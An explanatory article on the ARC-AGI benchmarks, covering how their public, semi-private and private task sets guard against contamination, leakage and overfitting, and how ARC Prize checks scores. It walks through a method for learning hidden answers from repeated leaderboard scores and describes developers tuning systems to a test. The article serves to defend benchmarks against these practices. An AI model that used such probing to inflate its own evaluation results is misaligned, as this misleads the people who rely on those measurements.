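# ARC-AGI's public, semi-private and private task sets, and how they guard against contamination

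## What ARC-AGI tests and why its tasks are split into sets

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks for artificial intelligence. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, made the first version, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, and released it with a theoretical paper. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience and built-in knowledge into skill at tasks it has not met before. In 2024, Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched ARC Prize, a nonprofit that now maintains the benchmark and runs a yearly competition on it. They also added "AGI", for artificial general intelligence, to the benchmark's name. The three versions are ARC-AGI-1 from 2019, ARC-AGI-2 from 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 from 2026.

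Every ARC-AGI score comes from one particular set of tasks. Some sets are published online with their answers and others are not published, so a percentage means little until the reader knows which set it comes from.

### The task format

An ARC-AGI-1 task has a few solved examples (3.3 on average, by Chollet's count) and usually one unsolved example. Each solved example is a pair of grids, an input and an output, and one unstated rule turns every input into its output. Grids range from 1×1 to 30×30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours, which the task files store as the digits 0 to 9. The solver has to infer the rule from the solved examples and then construct the missing output grid, including choosing its height and width.

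Here is an invented task, smaller than most real ones, in which 0 stands for black:

```
Demonstration 1       Demonstration 2       Test

0 2 0     0 0 0       0 0 0     0 0 0       0 0 7
0 0 0  →  0 0 0       4 0 0  →  0 0 0       0 0 0  →  ?
0 0 0     0 2 0       0 0 0     4 0 0       0 0 0

0 0 0
```

The first pair fits at least two rules: the coloured cell moves down two rows, or it falls to the bottom. In the second pair the cell moves down only one row, which leaves the rule that it falls to the bottom. The test grid has four rows, so the cell must fall three, a distance not shown in either demonstration. The correct answer is a grid with four rows and three columns, black except for a 7 in the bottom right corner. A three-row grid with the 7 in its bottom right corner scores zero, because only an exact match counts. A solver gets two attempts at each test input. The 2019 paper allowed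 three, to cover slightly ambiguous tasks and mistakes in entering a grid.

Solving such a task requires no language or facts about the world, just what psychologists call core knowledge: a sense of objects, small numbers, basic geometry and things that move towards a goal. People do well at these tasks. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a human needs about 30 seconds for an average ARC-AGI-1 task.

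### What a seen task stops measuring

If the falling-cell task and its answer were in a model's training text, the model could return the right grid without inferring any rule. A developer who had seen the task could also write a "fall to the bottom" function into the software, even if the model had never seen it. The system would then get the task right because a person had already worked out the rule. Chollet cared about this second case as much as the first. In his 2019 paper, he calls for "developer-aware generalization", meaning that the tasks must be new to both the system and the people who built it. ARC Prize warns in *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* that developers who know the problems "risk encoding their intelligence into the solution".

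Three terms for these failures recur in arguments about ARC-AGI scores.

**Contamination** is the presence of test tasks, or their answers, in a system's training data. It can happen without bad intent, because companies train large language models on huge collections of text and code, and the public ARC tasks are on GitHub, a code-sharing site. ARC Prize acknowledged in 2024 that many leading models had been trained on GitHub data, which includes the solutions to the public evaluation tasks and programs from past contests that solve similar tasks.

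**Leakage** is the escape of information about hidden tasks. It can happen when someone sends a hidden task to a model over the internet and the company that runs the model keeps a copy. Scores can also leak information. If an entrant adds a "fall to the bottom" function and the score on the hidden tasks goes up by one, the entrant has learned that a hidden task probably involves falling. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC-AGI-2*, call each published score a potential channel for such leakage, "however small".

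**Overfitting** is tuning to particular tasks in a way that raises the score without raising the ability the test is meant to measure. Contamination and leakage supply the information that training, or a developer, uses to overfit. *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (Melanie Mitchell, 2024) gives an example from outside ARC. A neural network had learned to play the video game Breakout to a very high score, but its performance collapsed when researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels. It had apparently learned which patterns of pixels go with which actions, but not general concepts such as "paddle" or "ball".

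Developers can overfit to ARC's public tasks without noticing. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* warns entrants against looking at the evaluation tasks during development and against repeatedly changing a program in response to its evaluation score. The second warning is hard to follow because engineers ordinarily work this way.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes a broader problem, "domain-specific overfitting", in which a developer prepares a system for ARC-type tasks in general, for instance by training it on many generated lookalikes. Keeping the hidden tasks secret does not prevent this, because it can happen without any of them leaking.

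Chollet's first safeguard was the design of the tasks. He wrote most of them by hand, because if one program had generated them all, a developer could reverse-engineer it and solve every task. Each task is also meant to have its own rule, so that knowing the answer to one gives little help with the next. Chollet acknowledged in the 2019 paper that, with only 1,000 tasks, some overlap in concepts was likely and shortcuts might exist. Unique rules also don't help when a task is itself in the training data, and the only way to prevent that is not to publish the task.

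### The four sets of ARC-AGI-1

ARC-AGI-1 today has 800 public tasks and 200 hidden ones.

The **public training set** holds 400 of the easier tasks. Newcomers can learn the format from them, and anyone may train a system on them. In principle, a solver should not need them, since every evaluation task has its own rule. Chollet expected them to serve mainly as a practice exam.

The **public evaluation set** holds another 400 tasks, generally harder, which developers use to test their own systems. Because anyone can access these tasks, a good score is weak evidence of reasoning. It could also result from tuning a system to those 400 tasks or from training data that included them, and outsiders usually cannot inspect a commercial model's training data to check.

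The **private evaluation set** holds 100 tasks that ARC Prize keeps to itself. Scores on it decided the final rankings of the 2020, 2022, 2023 and 2024 competitions. Entrants submit a program without receiving the tasks, and the program runs on a machine with no internet connection. Chollet also wanted to use the hidden set in a public contest, which he thought would quickly reveal any shortcut for solving ARC.

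The arrangement works for any system that its makers can package and hand over, including language models whose weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) are free to download. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini cannot run on a sealed machine because their owners keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an API, an interface that takes requests over the internet and sends back replies. To test one of these models, someone has to send the tasks to the company that owns it.

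People most wanted to see these models tested, but testing them on the private evaluation set would have meant giving that set to the companies with the strongest reasons to want it. A request contains the demonstration pairs and the test input, though the tester can withhold the answer. Withholding it protects very little, because anyone at the company could work out the rule from the demonstrations and fill in the missing grid in about half a minute.

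ARC Prize opened its 2024 competition on 11 June, and the most common criticism that day was partly about its ban on internet access. The next day, ARC Prize (2024) announced a second leaderboard, ARC-AGI-Pub, for systems that call commercial models. It would rank them on the public evaluation set and then check the results against "a new semi-private evaluation set".

Within about a week, a case showed the need for a hidden set whose tasks could be sent over the internet. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had GPT-4o write thousands of small Python programs for each task, revise the most promising, and vote on the answer. The method solved about half of a sample of public evaluation tasks, and Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris announced the result as far above the record of 34%. Mitchell pointed out in *On the "ARC-AGI" $1 Million Reasoning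 Challenge* that the two had mixed up the sets, since the 34% came from the private evaluation set. Greenblatt's method couldn't be run on that set because it needed the internet to reach GPT-4o and took longer than the contest allowed. It could still be compared with the earlier record-holder on the public evaluation set, but contamination or overfitting could have inflated either score there.

The **semi-private evaluation set** filled that gap with 100 tasks. ARC Prize does not publish them, but it sends them to commercial models and accepts that some may leak. In July, ARC Prize's *Community Newsletter 2* (2024) described the set only as a check against programs with hard-coded solutions to the public tasks, and the headline score still came from the public evaluation set. By December, the semi-private score had become the headline score because, according to ARC Prize's *2024 Progress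 on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), using these tasks keeps the 100 private tasks used in the main competition from leaking.

### Where the semi-private tasks came from

The 2019 paper lists 200 private evaluation tasks, twice the present number. The first competition, held in 2020 on the contest platform Kaggle, used only 100 of them, according to *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023). That left 100 unused, and a semi-private set of 100 tasks appeared four years later.

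The reserve presumably became the semi-private set. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Favole, Squillero and colleagues, 2026) states as fact that the organisers split the 200 tasks in two in 2024. Mitchell wrote in December 2024 that Chollet's original 1,000 tasks were "now split into four sets". Both may have made the same inference from the task counts, though.

ARC Prize's own descriptions do not fully match this account. The July newsletter called the semi-private set "a new and (for now) hidden dataset" and did not mention the reserve. *ARC-AGI-1*, ARC Prize's page on the benchmark, describes the 100 tasks as "hand selected", which fits poorly with a set made up of leftover tasks. Chollet and colleagues also mention "previously unused reserves" from earlier versions among the candidates for ARC-AGI-2. Either some of the leftover hundred never went into the semi-private set, or Chollet had more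 unpublished tasks than the 2019 paper counts.

The reserve is still the most likely source because the totals match exactly, but ARC Prize has not confirmed this in its announcements. The source makes little difference to contamination, since the tasks were unpublished either way. It matters more for whether the two hidden sets are equally hard, which nobody had formally checked when the semi-private set came into use.

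### The later versions

ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grid format and the four sets. The repository that holds its files, ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, has 1,000 public training tasks, some from ARC-AGI-1 and some new, though published descriptions give different totals. Each of the three evaluation sets has 120 tasks.

Its makers also assigned tasks to sets more carefully. They gave the hidden sets priority for newly written tasks and kept already public tasks public. Reviewers compared candidate tasks and flagged any two that a single program would probably solve, so that a public task would not reveal how to solve a hidden one. ARC Prize also dropped tasks from the evaluation sets if any entry in the 2020 contest had solved them, because it considered them vulnerable to brute-force search.

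ARC-AGI-1 used the private evaluation set for both the running scores during a contest and the final result. ARC-AGI-2 uses the semi-private set for the running scores and the private set only for the final ones, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's competition. The semi-private tasks can therefore leak in two ways, through requests to commercial models and through months of feedback to contestants, while the private set reveals much less. Although both sets are unpublished, a semi-private score on ARC-AGI-2 offers a somewhat weaker guarantee against contamination than a private score.

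ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles with small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions or solved examples and has to discover the rules, and what counts as winning, by acting. Unlike earlier versions, it has no public set for training or self-testing, and its 25 public games serve only to demonstrate the format. The Foundation deliberately made them easier than the hidden games, left out many of the hidden games' mechanics, and will not list scores on them on its official leaderboard. ARC-AGI-3 has 110 hidden games to its 25 public ones, whereas ARC-AGI-2 has 240 hidden tasks to 1,120 public ones. Even the private games are not completely sealed, since the Foundation gives them to what it calls "a very limited number of partners".

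| Version | Public training set | Public evaluation set | Semi-private evaluation set | Private evaluation set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 400 tasks | 400 tasks | 100 tasks, added in mid-2024 | 100 tasks |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 1,000 tasks | 120 tasks | 120 tasks | 120 tasks |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | none (25 public demonstration games) | none | 55 games | 55 games |

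## How an entry is scored on the hidden tasks

Hidden tasks are used in both the offline competition and ARC Prize's own tests of commercial models, and each can leak information in a different way. The competition leaves no stored requests, but it has published thousands of scores on the same tasks. With commercial models, the main worry is that the requests may be stored.

### The offline competition

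Kaggle runs each offline entry on a weak machine. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that each entry in 2024 had up to 12 hours on a single P100, a graphics processor then eight years old. That came to about $10 of computing for 100 tasks. The 2025 contest raised the allowance to about $50.

Entrants therefore build on small open models. Tufa Labs won a mid-contest prize in 2026 with a program that plays ARC-AGI-3's games by writing and running Python. The program used Qwen 3.6 27B (ARC Prize, 2026), which is small enough to run on the contest machine.

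The compute limit stops entrants from buying a higher score. It matters because brute-force program search, in which software tries combinations of simple grid operations until one reproduces the demonstrations, solves more tasks with more computing time, even without new ideas. In the 2020 contest, the best single entry solved 20% of the private evaluation set, but the organisers later found that the entries together had solved 49%. The teams behind these results all used some form of brute-force search. Chollet and colleagues conclude that a score now reflects both the method and its compute budget. They estimate that something like Greenblatt's method could reach 85%, the contest's target, by trying about 100 million programs per task, at a cost of millions of dollars.

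The 49% figure somewhat overstates what one program could have scored in 2020. It counts a task as solved if any team got it right, but a combined program would have had to pick that team's answer out of all the others. Extra spending also raised scores less than one might expect in 2024. The internet leaderboard, ARC-AGI-Pub, allowed about a thousand times as much spending per entry as Kaggle did, yet its top score was 53.6% on the semi-private set, against 55.5% for the top Kaggle entry on the private set. The two sets may differ in difficulty, so this comparison is rough. The 49% figure is more damaging to the tasks themselves, since a method that their makers consider uninformative about general intelligence had solved about half of the private set.

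Prizes go only to teams that publish their code. MindsAI submitted the 55.5% entry but kept its code closed, so it could not claim a prize. First place went to the ARChitects, with 53.5%. MindsAI knew how well it was doing when it chose not to publish. The rules in *ARC Prize 2025* require teams to publish before they see their official private scores. Publication also lets other teams build on the methods. The 2025 winner, NVARC, built on the ARChitects' 2024 entry. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, then combined NVARC's program with their own and reached 31.53% on the 2026 Kaggle leaderboard.

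### What a score gives away

From 2020 to 2024, four competitions used the same 100 private tasks for their running scores. Chollet and colleagues put the number of scores reported to participants at around 10,000. The true number could be higher, because the 2024 contest alone drew 17,789 entries, though some may have crashed without producing a score.

Suppose a program solves 40 of the 100 tasks, and its author wants to know whether its answer to task 37 was right. The author changes the program to submit a single black cell for that task and leaves its other answers unchanged. If the score drops to 39, the old answer was right. If it stays at 40, the old answer was almost certainly wrong, and the author can try other methods on task 37 until the score rises to 41. Shuffling the tasks would not fully prevent this, since the program could recognise the task by some feature, such as the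 size of its test grid.

Few entrants need to do this deliberately, because the usual practice of keeping changes that raise the score has a similar effect. Some of those changes help with ARC tasks in general, but others only happen to suit these 100 tasks.

The theory of reused test sets explains why this is worse than simply having many entrants. Call a program's true score the one it would get on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. A score on *n* tasks is an estimate of it. If people write *k* programs without seeing any scores, the probability that at least one program's measured score misses its true score by more than ε is at most

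```
2k · exp(−2ε²n)
```

With 100 tasks and one program, this formula guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the measured score is within about 14 percentage points of the true one. With 10,000 programs, it guarantees that all the scores are within about 25 points, so the margin grows very slowly with the number of programs. But the formula assumes that nobody wrote a program in response to an earlier score. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) points out that the guarantee fails when entrants use this feedback. On a leaderboard like Kaggle's, the possible error then grows far faster, with the square root of the number of submissions.

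A test of 100 yes-or-no questions shows how serious this problem can be. An entrant who knows nothing submits 100 sets of coin-flip answers, then reverses every answer in the sets that score below 50. The sets now average about 54 correct answers. The entrant then answers each question by a majority vote of the 100 sets and gets about 79 right, but would still get only about half right on new questions.

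ARC is much harder to exploit in this way. The answer to a task is a whole grid, so random guesses almost never score. In Blum and Hardt's scenario, entrants can also see the test questions and lack only the answers, while ARC's entrants see neither. The two researchers found little overfitting in the submissions to a real Kaggle contest. The 10,000 scores are therefore a reason for caution about late results on the ARC-AGI-1 private set, but they don't show that those results were inflated. Chollet and colleagues call the risk significant but do not estimate its size.

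Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, shows a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. In the example of task 37, the entrant would see 40 whether or not the old answer was right. Under this rule, the possible error grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, even if entrants revise their entries in response to every score. ARC Prize dealt with the problem mainly by adding a second set of tasks.

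### Separate tasks for the final ranking

Under the split that ARC-AGI-2 introduced in 2025, each entry runs on both the semi-private and the private tasks. Entrants can tune their programs to the running score on the semi-private tasks, but Kaggle withholds the private scores, which decide the final ranking, until the contest is over. A change that merely suits the semi-private tasks should therefore not help on the private ones. Case and Danger report that their program got through all 240 hidden tasks in under five minutes on contest hardware.

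NVARC's score was lower on the private set, as it would be if the team had overfitted to the running leaderboard, but the drop is too small to count as evidence of that. IntuitionLabs lists the team at 27.64% on Kaggle, and its final private score was 24.03%. IntuitionLabs does not say which set the first figure comes from, but under the 2025 rules a leaderboard score from during the contest would be semi-private. The difference is about four tasks out of 120, and a program that solves a quarter of such tasks can easily gain or lose four percentage points depending on which 120 it gets. NVARC would have won with either score, since the ARChitects came second with 16.53% and MindsAI third with 12.64%.

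The 2026 contest was a much harder test of the arrangement. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 8,466 teams submitted 98,208 entries to two Kaggle competitions, one on ARC-AGI-2 and one on ARC-AGI-3. The previous year's ARC-AGI-2 competition drew 15,154 entries. Four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2's private set, and Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports that the score came from hidden tasks in an offline test. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%.

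Few ARC-AGI scores are better protected against leakage than the 91.25%. Entrants had received scores on the private tasks only once before, at the end of the 2025 contest, so repeated feedback can explain very little of the result. The program also ran offline, and its code is open for others to inspect.

### How ARC Prize tests commercial models

ARC Prize can't use any of these safeguards when it tests a model such as GPT or Claude, so it relies on rules and agreements to limit what happens to the semi-private tasks it sends out. It had been testing commercial models since 2024, and in November 2025 it launched ARC Prize Verified to certify the scores.

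ARC Prize chooses which models to test, and its current policy requires a commercial provider to take in more than $10 million a month. ARC Prize reasons that commercial pressure to make models work well in general should discourage a company of this size from tuning them to one benchmark. This safeguard is fairly weak, because large companies also advertise their benchmark scores and can easily fund both kinds of work.

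Every provider must agree to zero data retention, which means not storing the requests or the replies. ARC Prize cannot inspect a provider's servers, so it relies on the contract and on trust. The policy's other main defence is to release a new version of the benchmark roughly every year, so that the most closely watched scores come from tasks that have been less exposed.

On ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the model receives a task and returns a grid. ARC Prize leaves tools such as code execution off by default and does not allow web search, because searching for part of a hidden task would send that part to the web. It scores a single run rather than an average of several. One lucky or unlucky task changes the score on ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set by 0.8 points, so a lead of a point or two over another model means little. ARC Prize often tests the same model at several levels of reasoning effort,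 which exposes the hidden tasks more than once.

Outside developers who build software around a commercial model can also get a verified score if ARC Prize picks their entry. They must publish the full solution and package it to run from a Kaggle notebook in under 12 hours. ARC Prize checks that the code does not log the tasks or call unknown services, then runs it on the semi-private set. The score is accepted only if it roughly matches the entry's score on the public evaluation set. One verified entry, from the startup Poetiq, raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, at $31 per task, according to *ARC Prize 2025*. That comes to about $3,700 for 120 tasks.

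The policy caps any semi-private run at $10,000, but ARC Prize has published ARC-AGI-3 runs that cost more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists 12 runs of one OpenAI model, which cost between $17,332 and $49,791 each. Neither the policy nor the results post explains this. ARC Prize may not have paid those amounts, since it calculates costs at retail prices and accepts free credits from AI companies. But the policy applies the cap to the run and makes no exception for donated credits. For now, a reader can't assume that an ARC-AGI-3 score cost less than $10,000 and would need to check the price published next to it.

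ARC Prize also limits a company's control over when its results appear. It publishes a public model's score within 30 days of finishing the test, and an unreleased model's score within 30 days of the model's release. The policy sets no deadline for a model that is never released, so a company could have a weak model tested and then shelve it. Private results would also give the company the kind of feedback that leaked information to Kaggle entrants. ARC Prize tells providers that its tests are not a development tool and that they should not expect repeated rounds of feedback, but it states no limit on the number of tests.

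If a company targets the evaluation sets or otherwise manipulates its results, ARC Prize can remove the scores, announce the removal publicly, and ban the company from future tests, permanently if necessary. ARC Prize's board makes these decisions with advice from an academic panel. When ARC Prize launched the Verified programme, it named four panel members and said the panel would audit the testing process. The current policy names three: Melanie Mitchell, the psychologist Todd Gureckis and the computer scientist Vishal Misra. They review the policy and the general approach but not every individual result, so it's possible that no one outside ARC Prize has checked a particular score.

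Some of the funding comes from the companies under test. Five AI labs donated to support ARC-AGI-3 when the Verified programme began. ARC Prize says that donors get no access to hidden tasks and no influence over testing or publication. It discloses its donors, and staff and board members with a personal interest in a lab must stay out of decisions about that lab. These rules are sensible, but ARC Prize enforces them itself. It also depends on the labs' cooperation as well as their money, because it can't test their models unless they accept its terms.

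### Claude Fable 5 and the 30-day rule

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and required every user to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on those terms. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the foundation said it would post results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

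Anthropic presented its restrictions on the model as safety measures. They included automatic filters that screened each prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI engineering. Retaining prompts probably served the same purpose. Someone planning a cyberattack can split the work into many harmless-looking requests, and the company can find the pattern later only if it has kept everyone's requests, including a benchmark tester's.

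Anthropic could have kept the tasks for 30 days without training on them, and might well have deleted them on schedule, but ARC Prize would have had no way to confirm this. ARC Prize also uses the same semi-private set to compare Anthropic with its competitors, and an exception for one company would have made it harder to hold the others to zero retention. Other testers faced the same problem, and some also withheld their unpublished questions from the model.

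The refusal kept Fable 5 off the leaderboard for months. In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that a system combining Fable 5 with an older Claude model scored about 99%. They ran the test themselves, on the 25 public games, so the result could not replace a verified one. On 3 September, Willison (2026) noted in *GPT‑6 Astra* that Fable 5 still had no published ARC-AGI-3 result.

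In December, Faisal reported that a later model in the same series, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 81.2% on ARC-AGI-3, the highest of any model under the Foundation's standard test conditions. If the Foundation ran that test under its own policy, Anthropic must have agreed not to keep the tasks, but Faisal does not explain whether Anthropic made an exception for the Foundation or dropped the 30-day rule.

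## How overfitting is detected, and what the checks miss

ARC Prize can't inspect a commercial model's training data, so it looks for signs of overfitting in the scores. Its main check is to subtract a system's score on the semi-private evaluation set from its score on the public evaluation set. A system that scored higher on the public tasks because it had seen them before should do worse on unpublished ones.

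### What makes up the gap

Imagine a system that has met none of the tasks. It would score 45% on the public evaluation set and 40% on the semi-private set, because the public tasks happen to be easier. Its developer then trains it on the public tasks, which adds 12 points to the public score. Some semi-private tasks have also leaked into its training data, and they add 4 points to the semi-private score. The system now scores 57% and 44%, a gap of 13 points. Leaving chance aside:

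```
gap = difference in difficulty
      + boost from exposure to public tasks
      − boost from exposure to semi-private tasks

13  = 5 + 12 − 4
```

ARC Prize sees only the 13-point gap between the public and semi-private scores. A system that had seen none of the tasks could produce the same gap if it found the public tasks 13 points easier. If more semi-private tasks leaked, raising the boost on that set from 4 points to 12, the gap would shrink to 5 points and the system would look less contaminated. ARC Prize therefore treats a gap that narrows over time as a possible sign of leakage. The gap can also narrow without leakage, since two scores close to 100% can't differ by much.

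### The 2024 scores

In June 2024, ARC Prize ran several systems on both sets to try out the new semi-private tasks. Later that year, an MIT team led by Ekin Akyürek submitted a joint entry with another research group.

| System | Public evaluation set | Semi-private evaluation set | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| icecuber, winner of the 2020 Kaggle contest | 39% | 17% | 22 |
| Akyürek and partners | 62.8% | 47.5% | 15.3 |
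| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 14% | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.5% | 3.5 |
| Greenblatt's method, using GPT-4o | 42% | 43% | −1 |

ARC Prize had intended all the evaluation sets to be equally hard. After the June tests, it said that the public tasks appeared easier and gave four possible reasons: small samples, contaminated models, solutions overfitted to public examples, and uncalibrated sets.

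The icecuber program has the widest gap between its public and semi-private scores, at 22 points. Luck can't explain a gap that large, because chance would typically produce only 4 or 5 points for such a program, given 400 public tasks and 100 semi-private ones. The program contains no language model, so it can't have learned the public tasks from GitHub, but its author could look at them when deciding which grid operations to include.

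Icecuber scored almost as well as Greenblatt's method on the public set, but Greenblatt's method solved two and a half times as many tasks on the semi-private set. Its gap of −1 point between the two sets doesn't prove that public tasks in GPT-4o's training data didn't help. The typical chance error is 5 or 6 points, so the true gap could be close to 10. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 7-point gap could come from chance and easier public tasks alone.

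Akyürek's entry is harder to judge. It used test-time training, briefly retraining the model on each task's solved examples before it answered. Its public score was 15.3 points higher than its semi-private score, which exceeds the 10-point gap that ARC Prize's current policy allows for ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize still listed the entry, perhaps because it applied a looser limit in 2024. If the public tasks were 5 or more points easier, chance could account for the rest of the gap.

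Scores from the same period offer a little evidence on whether the two hidden sets are equally hard. Chollet and colleagues report that icecuber scored 17% on the semi-private set and 20% on the private one, while the ARChitects' 2024 program scored 56% and 53.5%. The differences are small and in opposite directions, so neither set looks clearly easier.

### How large a gap is too large

ARC Prize now requires entries from outside developers to have public and semi-private scores within 10 points of each other on ARC-AGI-1, 3 points on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 points on ARC-AGI-3.

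The ARC-AGI-2 limit is so tight because ARC Prize matched the difficulty of that version's evaluation sets. It paid 407 people to try candidate tasks in supervised sessions and calculated the share of people attempting each task who solved it completely. It then distributed the tasks so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between the public, semi-private and private evaluation sets. Only 2 to 10 people attempted each task, so the figure for a single task is rough, but much of the error averages out over the 120 tasks in a set.

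Even so, 3 points leaves little room for luck. Suppose a system can solve half of all tasks of this kind, and each set is an independent random draw of 120 tasks. The standard error of the gap, which is roughly the size of a typical chance difference, is then

```
√(0.5 × 0.5 / 120  +  0.5 × 0.5 / 120)  ≈  0.065
```

or about 6.5 points. An honest entry would stay within the 3-point limit only about a third of the time.

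The true figure is probably lower, because ARC Prize matched the sets to keep one from getting more hard tasks than the other, as can happen with random drawing. If a system solved exactly the tasks that people find easy, it would score the same on two sets with the same mix of easy and hard tasks. But real AI systems don't follow human difficulty that closely, and ARC Prize matched only the averages. If matching cut the standard error in half, about a third of honest entries at this level would still exceed the limit. The policy doesn't explain why ARC Prize chose 3 points.

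The ARC-AGI-1 limit is looser, at ten points. That is nearly twice the standard error for a system that solves half the tasks, though the public set is easier, which takes up some of the margin. A looser limit also misses more overfitting, and a boost of several points from exposure to public tasks could easily stay within it.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a small neural network from the Singapore lab Sapient, attracted wide attention in mid-2025 with a reported 41% on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation set. ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private set and measured 32%, a drop of just under 10 points. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* describes the drop as at the high end of normal, and notes that an overfitted model could have fallen to about 10%.

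HRM had trained on the solved examples from the 400 public evaluation tasks, but not on the answers to their test grids. When ARC Prize removed all the other training tasks, HRM still scored 31% on the public set, so most of its score came from training on solved examples from the tasks it was tested on. This didn't create a large gap between its public and semi-private scores, because HRM must train on the solved examples of any task it attempts, including the semi-private ones. The check was therefore fair, and it supported Sapient's score.

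This check could not show whether HRM's brain-inspired design explained its score, as Sapient claimed. To find out, ARC Prize had to test the system's components separately. When it replaced Sapient's design with an ordinary network of the same size, the new score came within about 5 points of the original.

### Training that raises both scores

Comparing public and semi-private scores does not detect domain-specific overfitting. If training on generated lookalike tasks adds 15 points to both scores, the gap between them stays the same.

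Akyürek and colleagues did this openly on a smaller scale. According to ARC Prize, their results improved after they trained on 400,000 generated ARC-like tasks. The two scores in the table don't show how much of the 47.5% came from that training.

A large lab could go much further without seeing any hidden tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* outlines a simple method in which the lab asks a model to invent tasks and solve them, checks the solutions automatically, trains the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeats. This could produce millions of tasks, enough to cover most kinds of rule that ARC puzzles use. The paper argues that reasoning models benefit more from such practice than earlier systems did, because they can adapt what they have learned to tasks slightly different from those they trained on.

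Matching the hidden and public sets more closely makes this problem worse. It makes a gap between the scores easier to interpret, but it also lets developers gain more on the hidden tasks by practising on imitations of the public ones.

ARC Prize believes this kind of overfitting has already happened on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Its published evidence is a line of reasoning that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think produced during testing: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC's task files contain only digits, and viewing software displays 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC Prize's prompt didn't mention the benchmark or its colours, so the model must have recognised the format and supplied the colour code itself.

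Gemini is unlikely to have guessed the colour code by luck, since other codes exist and the standard one for computer terminals makes 3 yellow and 6 cyan. The line is good evidence that Gemini's training data included ARC material, probably a lot of it. This is hardly surprising, since the public tasks had been online for years.

The line doesn't show that Google targeted the benchmark, that knowing the colours raised Gemini's score, or that any hidden task leaked. The paper's reference for the line leads to results on ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* acknowledges that ARC Prize can't tell whether the overfitting was accidental or intentional, or measure how much it helped.

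### Hidden games unlike the public ones

ARC-AGI-3's designers made the hidden games differ from the public ones so that practising on imitations of the public games would help less. They also wanted every game to differ from the rest, so they checked, as with ARC-AGI-2's tasks, whether one program could solve two games. They considered a pair too similar if that program was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

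An experiment before the launch suggested that preparing on a few games doesn't reliably help with others. The Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses, software that presents the game to a model, keeps its notes and passes on its moves. The researchers worked with three public games, and the Foundation then tested their harnesses on the full public set. Among the games the researchers hadn't worked with, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one but left it at 0% on another.

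This design makes the public and semi-private scores much harder to compare. ARC Prize's documents also conflict on which games are easier. *ARC-AGI-3*, from April 2026, describes the public games as easier for both people and AI. In its current policy, ARC Prize calls them harder and expects semi-private scores to be higher. ARC Prize may have changed its mind after testing more models, but the policy doesn't explain the difference.

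The disagreement matters for spotting leaks, because a model scoring 10 points higher on the semi-private games than on the public ones would be normal under the policy but a warning sign if the paper is right. Zeng and colleagues report that in July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones. That fits the paper's account better, but with only 25 public games and 55 semi-private ones, the difference could easily be chance.

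The new design also cannot rule out domain-specific overfitting. A lab could train a model on thousands of generated games, and some of their mechanics would probably resemble those of the hidden games. The official leaderboard excludes systems built specially for ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize has no direct way to know whether a lab trained a general-purpose model for the benchmark.

### GPT-6 Astra and the effect of the harness

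ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives the two models 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private set in May 2026. The harness turned out to explain a large part of these low early scores on the hidden games, which could otherwise suggest that the models had overfitted to grid puzzles and failed when the format changed.

An ARC-AGI-3 score depends on both whether a model wins and how many actions it takes. For each completed level, the Foundation divides a human baseline number of actions by the model's number and squares the result, up to a cap. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline, for example because it forgot how the game works, gets 25% for the level.

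OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) found that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from its past moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, in which the model continues from a summary of the earlier conversation. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

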